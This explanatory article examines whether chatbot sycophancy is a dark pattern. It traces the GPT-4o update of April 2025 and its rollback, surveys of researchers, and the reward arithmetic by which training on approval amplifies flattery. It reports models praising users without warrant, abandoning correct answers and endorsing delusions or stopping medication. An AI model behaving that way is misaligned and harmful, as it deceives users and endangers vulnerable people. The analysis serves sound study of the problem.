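# Whether AI sycophancy and other behaviours learned in training count as dark patterns

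## What dark patterns and sycophancy are

A dark pattern is a design that steers, deceives or pressures users into choices they would not otherwise make, usually to the provider's benefit. The term comes from web design. In research on large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user when this is not warranted.

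People have begun to link sycophancy with dark patterns. In August 2025, three former officials of American consumer-protection agencies published Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy*, a list of harms and open questions that includes "manipulation via dark patterns" among the harms. A chatbot that tells people what they want to hear may keep them coming back, much as a confusing website may keep them paying. But somebody designed the website, whereas the flattery usually comes from the model's training and can arise without anyone asking for it.

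### Tricks on a screen

Someone might join a streaming service in a minute with a card number, but have to search through menus for a cancellation page mentioned nowhere else, or phone during office hours, to leave. A persistent customer can still cancel, but many people give up or forget, and pay for another month. Designers call this pattern "hard to cancel". The UK advocacy group Citizens Advice surveyed more than 2,000 British adults and found that they lost £50–100 a year on unwanted subscriptions, according to Deceptive Patterns' *Harm to individuals*, a chapter from a book by Harry Brignull, the designer who coined the term "dark patterns".

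Another familiar dark pattern is revealing extra charges only at the end of checkout. Until mid-2010 the travel site hotels.com held back extra-guest charges, taxes and fees until the last moment, so its rooms looked cheaper than they were. Later that year the company redesigned the site to show full prices in the search results. Brignull describes the case in *Dark Patterns*, an article for the web-design magazine *A List Apart*, and explains why such charges tend to be small. A customer would probably notice $100 added to a $20 purchase and leave, but hardly any would start again on another site to avoid an "order processing fee" of a few dollars.

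The name "dark patterns" dates from 8 July 2010, when Brignull (2010) published a short blog post, *Dark Patterns*, asking other designers to send him examples. Bad design normally comes from laziness or mistakes, he wrote, and designers already had a word for that, "antipattern". He wanted a word for bad design that someone had crafted carefully, with a solid grasp of psychology, to trick people into doing things. He left out plain scams, which he thought clumsy and easy to spot, and focused on respectable products, such as airline websites that slip insurance into the basket or mailing lists that demand a long-forgotten password before they let anyone unsubscribe.

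Brignull founded the website Dark Patterns that year and repeated on its front page that these designs "are not mistakes". The site is now called Deceptive Patterns. Its profile of him, *Dr Harry Brignull*, lists the EU's Digital Services Act and the California Privacy Rights Act among the laws that refer to concepts the site first documented.

So the idea of a designer who means to trick people was there from the start, but Brignull soon loosened it. In his article for A List Apart, he allowed that some businesses adopt dark patterns "by mistake or misadventure", get used to the revenue, and then cannot bring themselves to give it up. In those cases, a dark pattern can exist without anyone having designed it to trick people.

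He also described how companies can slide into dark patterns without much thought through A/B testing, which gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares how they respond. Brignull asked his readers to picture three versions of a form that collects permission to send marketing emails. The first has clearly labelled boxes to tick for the emails. The second makes users choose an answer before they can go on. The third has two boxes, only the first of which has a double negative in its label, so people who tick both or neither still give some permission. The third form will probably win, because the test measures how many permissions are collected and not whether anyone understood the question. Brignull concluded that over-zealous testing may be making the web "evolve toward dark patterns". He offered this as a thought experiment and gave no test results, but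 the logic is hard to fault, since a company that ships whatever scores best will sometimes ship a deceptive design.

### Two kinds of flattery

Position sycophancy is unwarranted deference to what the user claims or believes. For example, a chatbot correctly says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but apologises and changes its answer when the user replies that it is surely Sydney. Person sycophancy is unwarranted praise or validation of the user's abilities, character or feelings, such as calling a user a rare talent after they paste in an ordinary short story.

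In everyday English, "sycophancy" is an accusatory word. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, report that the major dictionaries agree on insincere praise of people with power or status, given out of self-interest. For example, a courtier might praise the king's poetry, which he doesn't think is good, because he hopes for a post. Research on human communication uses the word in the same sense. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, describe human sycophancy as deliberate manoeuvring for personal or professional gain, through open flattery or the quieter methods that psychologists call ingratiation, such as conspicuous agreement with the boss.

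Early writing on AI safety often treated sycophancy as strategic or deceptive, but researchers now tend to use the word for a pattern in a model's answers and leave open whether a motive lies behind it. Ye and colleagues do this because nobody can observe intent in most experiments. Du and colleagues go further, holding that AI systems have no intentions or conscious goals and that sycophancy in a chatbot emerges from training data, training objectives and design choices. The first position allows that a model might have something like a motive that experiments fail to reveal, but the second rules this out. On either view, a researcher can call an answer sycophantic without first showing that anything or anyone was insincere.

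Du and colleagues point out another difference, which makes the chatbot more like the website. People often flatter each other in front of others, in meetings or at parties, where onlookers can ridicule the flattery. A chatbot's flattery reaches one person in private, usually with no onlookers.

### What researchers count as sycophancy

Researchers who leave motive out of the definition still disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers from 2023 to 2026 and sorted the behaviours in them by whether the answer concerns the user's position or the user as a person. They also separated explicit behaviour, such as open agreement or praise, from implicit behaviour, which works through framing, omission or tone. They then divided positions into verifiable claims and matters of opinion, and responses to the person into those about traits and those about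 emotions. The table shows the number of papers in each of the eight resulting categories, and a paper can fall into several.

| What the answer responds to | Explicit form | Implicit form |
|---|---|---|
| Position: verifiable claims | Contradicts a correct answer to match the user's error (44 papers) | Carries on without correcting a false premise (11) |
| Position: opinions and values | Adopts the user's opinion or moral stance (30) | Selects evidence or leaves out alternatives in the user's favour (16) |
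| Person: traits | Praises the user's abilities, character or work (12) | Shows deference or lowers its standards (1) |
| Person: emotions | Endorses the user's feelings, warranted or not (11) | Avoids feedback that might cause discomfort (5) |

Researchers have mostly studied the cases of sycophancy that are easiest to score. When a question has a right answer, an experimenter can count how often the model abandons it. Overly gentle feedback on someone's business plan is harder to score because there is no right answer to compare it with.

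The lopsidedness matters when anyone reports that a model has become less sycophantic. Ye and colleagues compare two standard tests. SycEval measures whether a model gives way when a user disputes its factual answer, and it ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic of the models tested. ELEPHANT measures validation and framing in personal advice, and it ranks Gemini as the least sycophantic. The rankings can both be right because the tests measure different things. Ye and colleagues also cite experiments by Vennemeyer and colleagues, who found that agreement and praise have separate representations inside a model and that researchers can turn one up or down without changing the other, so a developer could fix the Canberra problem without fixing the rare-talent problem.

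Ye and colleagues then asked 106 researchers to rate 24 descriptions of model behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). All the researchers had written about sycophancy or a closely related subject, and 47 had papers in the review. Almost all of them (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems.

The experts differed a great deal over the particular behaviours. Statisticians measure this kind of agreement with a reliability coefficient, which is 1 when all raters give identical scores and 0 when their scores have nothing in common. The coefficient for a single expert's ratings was .184, so less than a fifth of the variation came from the behaviours, and the rest came from differences between the experts and from noise. The coefficient for the average of all 106 experts was .960. Ye and colleagues treat the gap between the two figures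 as evidence that the concept is fragmented. This argument is slightly odd, because averaging over 106 people cancels out most of their disagreements, and the textbook formula for averaging turns .184 into .960 whatever the subject. The lower figure is more informative. The experts as a group produce a stable ranking of behaviours, but any two of them may well disagree about a given case.

The behaviour with the highest rating, at 2.13, was changing a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user pushes back. Position sycophancy in general was rated about the same whether it was explicit (1.13 on average) or implicit (1.20). Behaviour directed at the person was rated much higher when it was explicit (1.15 on average, and 1.74 for unwarranted praise) than when it was implicit (0.14, which is close to neutral).

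That last number should be read with caution. The descriptions behind it include leaving out feedback that might hurt the user's feelings, but also mirroring the user's communication style and keeping a generally positive tone, which few people would call flattery. Different items might have given a higher average. The sample was also 84% academic and about two-thirds American. Still, the result complicates the comparison between sycophancy and dark patterns. According to Brignull, a dark pattern works best when it is too small to bother about, but these experts were least willing to use the word "sycophancy" for small, hard-to-notice ways of catering to the user's self-regard.

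### Where the flattery comes from

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published after withdrawing an overly flattering update to GPT-4o, describes how a chatbot learns its behaviour. Developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers to a prompt, the training system scores them, and the developers' software adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. The score is called the reward signal.

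OpenAI combines several reward signals when it trains a model. Some measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The company decides how much weight each signal gets, and the mix shapes the model's final behaviour.

In training on human feedback, some of these scores are based on people's judgments. Paid raters may compare answers, or ordinary users may press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Signals that a user liked an answer are called approval feedback. Such feedback is useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers. If people press thumbs-up a little more often when the chatbot takes their side, taking their side scores a little better and becomes more common over many rounds of adjustment. Flattery of this kind is a learned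 behaviour, one that training made more likely because it scored well, though no one specified it.

Most of the experts in the survey by Ye and colleagues accept some version of this explanation. When asked, 88.7% agreed that training on human preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy, and 1.9% disagreed. The statement that sycophancy is "trained into LLMs [large language models] to optimize user satisfaction", which suggests more of a purpose, got 81.1% agreement and 12.3% disagreement. The survey doesn't show why more people disagreed with this statement, but its wording is ambiguous. It could mean that developers wanted the flattery, or that they wanted satisfied users and got flattery as a side effect.

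OpenAI runs A/B tests when a new version of the model is almost ready. It gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers they prefer side by side, and their usage patterns. Usage patterns are engagement feedback, meaning signals of how much or how often people use a product. A flattering model may do well on all of these, for roughly the same reason that the form with the double negative does well at collecting permissions. Georgetown Law's questions for AI companies include whether they have run A/B tests of sycophantic against non-sycophantic behaviour to see the effect on growth, retention or paid subscriptions. A company that ran such tests and then released the flattering version because it improved those figures would look much like the designers Brignull had in mind.

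It is harder to say whether flattery is a dark pattern when no one designed it. Somebody wrote the double negative in Brignull's devious form, even if a test picked that wording. A chatbot's flattering answers emerge in training, and user ratings reinforce them. People chose the reward signals and approved the release, but none of them had to think of the flattery, let alone want it.

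## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025. OpenAI had launched it in May 2024 and issued five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. The update that reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the chatbot give so much praise that OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI published two explanations, a short one on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. Reporters for the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal later interviewed people inside the company, many of whom spoke anonymously. These accounts agree on most of the story but differ on whether anyone had warned about sycophancy before the release. More details may become public because 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

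### What changed in training

OpenAI's engineers usually test many small adjustments to training separately, combine the promising ones in a single model and then evaluate that model for launch. In April, these included better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's "early assessment", in its post of 2 May, was that each may have helped make the model sycophantic once they were combined.

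One adjustment added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". To use invented numbers, suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the primary signal makes up four-fifths of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If engineers change only the weighting, so that the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.5, and the model would learn to flatter.

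OpenAI has not disclosed the real weights or what the primary signal measured, so nobody outside the company can check this explanation, but it fits what employees later told the New York Times. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that teams at OpenAI examined the update after the complaints and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

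Neither of OpenAI's posts describes anyone asking for flattery. OpenAI's training produced sycophancy even though the company's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it at the time.

### What people at OpenAI knew before the launch

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and give the fullest account of how the company chose this version. Engineers produced many candidates for the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then gave these to some users in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of a version known inside the company as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

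OpenAI confirms the outline of this account. It says that its offline evaluations, which staff run without involving users, "generally looked good", and that the small number of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. It does not give usage figures for this model, so the four employees are the only source for the higher rate of daily return.

Before a launch, experienced OpenAI staff also talk to the model to catch problems that the automated tests and A/B tests miss, a step the company informally calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers thought the new model felt slightly off. But according to OpenAI, none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

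The New York Times investigation reports a much more specific warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off. The reporters describe HH as too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem.

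The two accounts could both be true. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so the Slack channel may have been part of that wider discussion rather than the formal testing of HH. A complaint about tone could also have been a vaguer way of describing flattery. But if the team wrote before the launch that HH was sycophantic, OpenAI's statement that testers hadn't explicitly flagged the problem is true only in a procedural sense. Hill and Valentino-DeVries place the channel before the launch decision but don't date it, and neither they nor OpenAI has published the messages.

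OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as mirroring the user and emotional reliance on the chatbot, but OpenAI had not made that work part of its pre-release checks. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly dealt with harm done by malicious users, so a chatbot that flattered well-meaning users could pass all of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that a researcher had identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022. They add that OpenAI was already working on tests for sycophancy when it released HH.

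In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders had already received a rush of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, confirmed on the record to Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails got the new behaviour "on our radar". These people were writing about earlier versions of GPT-4o, not HH, but the leadership learned from the emails that the chatbot's manner could affect some users very strongly.

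Also in March, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published research on ChatGPT and emotional well-being, which included a month-long study of 981 people. On average, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely or distressed people may talk to a chatbot more. The safety researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team for this, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company didn't pursue the idea for months.

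When OpenAI had to decide whether to launch HH, the model had good test scores and users liked it, but some testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI describes the choice as whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and a week later called this the wrong decision.

### From release to rollback

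OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It expected users to find the update fairly subtle, and later regretted not announcing it properly, though Altman posted on X that Friday that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Complaints began almost at once. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Another asked if he was one of the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT told him that he might be closer to that than he realised, according to Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article from February 2026. These users were baiting ChatGPT, but other examples were more worrying. The software engineer Goedecke, in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, mentions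 posts in which ChatGPT agreed with people that they were prophets sent by God, or that they were right to stop taking their medication.

OpenAI monitored the model's use and people's feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that the model wasn't behaving as it had hoped. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying"; Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes the statement in full. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it first, according to BGR's *The ChatGPT Personality Update That Drove Everyone Crazy Was Finally Fixed*, and everyone had it by late Tuesday.

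The A/B tests may have measured users' preferences quite accurately, despite the outcry over the update. The loudest critics were people who post about AI on social media, and Goedecke warned at the time that they don't represent most ChatGPT users, many of whom may have enjoyed the validation. But OpenAI later acknowledged that the tests couldn't show whether the model had become sycophantic.

### Whether training on thumbs was new

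OpenAI's two posts give different impressions of how thumbs data entered the training. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI presents such data as part of its normal method, saying that it teaches its models to apply the Model Spec partly by "incorporating user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback". It says its mistake in April was to focus too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI wrote that the update had "introduced an additional reward signal" made from thumbs data, which sounds like something new.

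Several readers took the second post to mean that OpenAI had only just started using thumbs data to train its models. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he was surprised this seemed to be the first time the data had influenced the model in this way, since OpenAI had been collecting it for a couple of years. Goedecke concluded that OpenAI had not previously used the data for reinforcement learning.

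OpenAI didn't say that, and its two posts are compatible if it had previously used thumbs data in another way, such as picking out good answers for the model to imitate, and in April turned the data into a separate score for reinforcement learning. In any case, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on its users' preferences. People involved in the training told the Wall Street Journal that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates to GPT-4o, according to Mint. Most likely, users' approval had been shaping GPT-4o for some time, and the April update used it in a new way and gave it more weight. If so, the episode looks less like a one-off accident with an untried training signal, and OpenAI had longer to notice how training on approval affects a model.

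Mikhail Parakhin, who had previously run Microsoft's Bing search engine, offered a very different explanation on X. He wrote that when "we" were first releasing the memory feature, the plan was to let users see the profiles the system had built of them. But he said people were "ridiculously sensitive" and objected when a profile mentioned narcissistic tendencies, so the developers had to hide the profiles. "Hence this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), he added.

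If Parakhin is right, the chatbot's developers deliberately trained it to flatter users so that it wouldn't offend them with what it had inferred about them. Goedecke, who quotes the remark, calls it "a shockingly upfront disclosure from an AI insider" and finds it plausible. He also asked o3, an OpenAI model that had access to memory but supposedly hadn't had the flattery training, to criticise his personality, and it mostly made minor complaints about how he used chatbots. The remark is weak evidence about the April update. Parakhin had worked at Microsoft, not OpenAI, and it isn't clear whose memory feature he meant by "we". OpenAI has not confirmed his account, and the press investigations don't repeat it.

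### Approval in training, engagement at the launch

Critics soon accused OpenAI of building a chatbot to keep people hooked. Within days of the rollback, Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) picked up a comment by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who described the company as "optimizing for engagement". The published evidence about the training doesn't support this accusation. The signal that OpenAI disclosed was approval feedback, and the company did not mention rewarding the model for time spent, long conversations or return visits. Journalists who investigated the update also blamed exchanges that users liked. OpenAI has never published a complete list of its reward signals, so an engagement signal can't be ruled out, but nobody has reported one.

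OpenAI used engagement feedback later, when it chose which version to release. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. He told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI had hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. He recalled that some colleagues couldn't see why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT. The reporters write that by April 2025 the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended this measure by saying that people return when ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

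OpenAI has confirmed that it tracks return visits and includes usage patterns in its A/B tests. HH reportedly did better on daily returns, but this has not been confirmed. Nobody has said how much this result counted in the release decision compared with the evidence that users preferred HH's answers. Still, a company that releases whichever version people return to most has selected for engagement, even if it trained every version on approval alone.

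### What became of GPT-4o

The model was still flattering after the rollback. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, and told users that its behaviour was "more balanced". But Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of the versions he meant. Mint also describes GG as still sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. So from the end of April, OpenAI knowingly ran a model that its chief executive had called too flattering, though it was milder than HH.

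In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Many users found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. The backlash was so strong that OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In a livestreamed Q&A in October, Altman said that some users really loved GPT-4o and that it was also causing some users harm "that they really didn't want".

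That same month Turley declared a "Code Orange." According to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack, he wrote that the company was under more competitive pressure than ever before and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that the company confirmed this.

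On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told staff to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT. His memo called for "better use of user signals", according to Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) in the Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. They explain that these signals include one-click feedback from users, and that an earlier shift towards such feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic but had also greatly increased ChatGPT's daily users. They write that Altman now believed the company had mitigated the worst effects and could have the benefits.

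Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, citing the Journal, reports that the memo also said OpenAI should be "at the top of things like LM arena". LM Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by which of two answers people prefer, so a company that wants to top it has another reason to train for approval. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirms from its own sources that the memo exists, but reports that Altman didn't specify which fixes should come first. The emphasis on user signals therefore rests on the Journal's reporting.

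These later decisions differ from the April one in what people knew at the time. In April, OpenAI's managers could say they hadn't understood what the thumbs data would do to the model. By December they had written publicly about that effect. If the Journal's report is accurate, Altman asked for more use of the same kind of feedback, knowing its side effect but trusting that his staff could now control it. Whether such knowledge amounts to intent is a separate question.

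In late January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good on 13 February, giving as its reason that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model on a given day. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων*, a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, estimates that this could be around 800,000 people. The figure was low partly because OpenAI offered the model only to subscribers paying at least $20 a month, who had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials said in internal meetings that they were also retiring the model because they had found its potential for harm hard to contain and wanted to move people to safer ones.

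More than 20,000 people signed petitions over the retirement, one of which demanded "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT‑4o". OpenAI still removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the planned date, along with four other models, including the original GPT-5.

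## How training on feedback produces flattery

OpenAI believes its April update flattered users partly because a score based on their ratings weakened the influence of an older score that had kept flattery down. Outsiders can't rerun that training, but the general mechanism is public, and simple arithmetic shows how a model can learn to flatter without anyone asking for it. It is harder to say how much of the flattery in today's chatbots comes from this mechanism, and researchers disagreed sharply about it in 2026.

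### From ratings to rewards

A chatbot produces far too many answers in training for people to rate them all, so developers collect a limited number of human judgments and train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict them. Typically a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model scores each answer, and the developers adjust the model until its scores fit the raters' choices.

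Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons that predicts raters' choices using only the gap between two answers' scores. If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. If one answer leads by 1.0, it predicts that raters will pick that answer 73% of the time, and a lead of 1.5 raises this to 82%. A slight preference, 55% to 45%, corresponds to a lead of only 0.2.

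The reward model learns which answers people pick, whatever their reasons. If people sometimes pick an answer because it takes the user's side, the reward model will tend to score side-taking higher, even in answers that no person has rated.

The reward model's scores then steer the chat model's reinforcement learning. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, since a chat model that chases the score without limit tends to end up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. If β (beta) stands for the strength of this penalty, the best the chat model can do is:

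new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Here exp(x) means 2.718 to the power of x, and ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be rescaled to add up to 100%. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and a smaller β makes it grow faster. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same formula but defines β as the reciprocal of the β used here, so a larger β in that paper means that reward has a stronger effect. The formula describes the optimum, which real training only approximates.

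### A worked example

Suppose people repeatedly show a chatbot mediocre business plans. The starting model gives a frank answer 70% of the time and a flattering one 30%. The primary reward signal scores the frank answer 1.0 higher, while a signal based on thumbs-up ratings scores the flattering answer 1.5 higher. β is 0.5. All these numbers are invented.

| Reward used in training | Reward for frank answer | Reward for flattering answer | Frank answers afterwards | Flattering answers afterwards |
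|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 70% | 30% |
| Primary signal alone | 1.0 | 0 | 94.5% | 5.5% |
| Half primary, half thumbs | 0.5 | 0.75 | 58.6% | 41.4% |

With the primary signal alone, training multiplies the frank answer's probability by exp(1.0 / 0.5), or about 7.4, and flattery almost disappears. When both signals have a weight of one half, the flattering answer scores only 0.25 higher, but training still makes it more common than in the starting model.

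No one asked for flattery in either case. The engineers chose two weights, and they may have thought the thumbs ratings measured how useful people found the answers. With these numbers, training increases flattery when the primary signal's weight is below 60%, so this can happen even if the thumbs ratings have less weight than the primary signal.

A weak penalty can also turn raters' slight preference for flattery into a strong tendency in the model. If the engineers keep the equal weights but lower the penalty β from 0.5 to 0.1, flattery rises to 84%. At that setting, a reward model that had learned only a 55-to-45 preference for flattering answers would raise flattery from 30% to 76%.

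### Whether people rate agreement highly

The example assumes that ratings favour flattery. In the classic test of this assumption, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer of each pair. They had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these labels. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen comparisons, about as many as a large preference model built from the same data.

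Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people picked. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chances of being picked by more than about 6 percentage points, other things being equal. Truthful answers were also more likely to be picked.

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote three kinds of reply to a user who believed one: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but for the hardest misconceptions it put the agreeing answer first 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions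 got harder.

The 95% figure probably overstates how well ordinary flattery does, because the researchers used a preference model to select each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers were also judging responses to other people's misconceptions, and they couldn't look anything up. Some presumably chose the false answer because it was well written and they didn't know better. Raters can therefore reward agreement with a mistake even when they don't want flattery.

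Agreement is sycophantic only when it is unwarranted, and the 23 features didn't distinguish users who were right from users who were wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, did so in three datasets of human judgments. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

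| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the part of the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public voting site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people generally like agreement. They add that a model could still learn from sound ratings to agree whether or not the user is right, if agreement is rewarded mostly because users are mostly right.

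The +23.4 for Chatbot Arena stands out. When someone made an unjustified moral or personal claim, visitors to the site clearly favoured the answer that went along with it. This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, who expect ratings to favour agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person tends to share the prompt's mistakes. Arena visitors judge answers to their own prompts, as do ChatGPT users who press thumbs-up. But the conjecture doesn't explain why HH-RLHF has the larger gap overall, and the datasets differ in many other ways, including the instructions to the judges.

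### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues also worked out when optimisation turns such a tilt into more sycophancy. Say the starting model agrees with a user's false belief with probability p. Their result is that the change in this probability equals

p × (1 − p) × (average factor for agreeing answers − average factor for correcting answers) / overall average factor

where the "factor" is the exponential that multiplies each answer's probability. In the worked example this gives 0.21 × (4.48 − 2.72) / 3.25, or 11.4 percentage points, which is the rise from 30% to 41.4%. The formula also shows that a model that almost never agrees with false beliefs has little agreement for training to amplify, unless the reward for it is very large.

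Whether training makes a model more or less sycophantic depends on whether agreement or correction earns more reward. When the push from training is weak, comparing the average rewards is enough to tell. Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons and the reward model can still favour correction on average, because a few blatant cases that raters punish severely can outweigh a lot of mild flattery. Suppose agreement wins by 55 to 45 in nine kinds of comparison and loses by 95 to 5 in a tenth. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the nine narrow wins add up to about 1.8 and the one heavy loss subtracts about 2.9, so correction has the higher average reward.

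Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The correcting answers had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers did on roughly 30–40%. The researchers then drew several answers from a chat model and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. This result is less informative than the 30–40% figure, because choosing answers by score nearly guarantees it.

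Sharma and colleagues found similarly mixed effects at Anthropic. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model's feedback on users' texts became more biased towards what the user liked, and it repeated users' mistakes more often. Yet some forms of sycophancy declined when the researchers used the preference model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude. Training on preferences can increase or reduce sycophancy, so a developer has to measure its effect.

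### Warmth and written rubrics

Training a model for another trait, such as warmth, can also make it sycophantic. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 answers in a warmer tone. Their instructions, published in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to preserve every factual detail while adding encouragement and validating the user's feelings. The researchers then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, to imitate the warmer answers, without using ratings or a reward model.

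The warm models made more mistakes on questions about medicine, trivia, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than that of the original models, 11 points higher when the user stated a wrong belief, and 11.9 points higher when the user mentioned feeling sad. The abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, but the averages for the four tests range from 4.9 to 8.6. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could easily have missed the problem.

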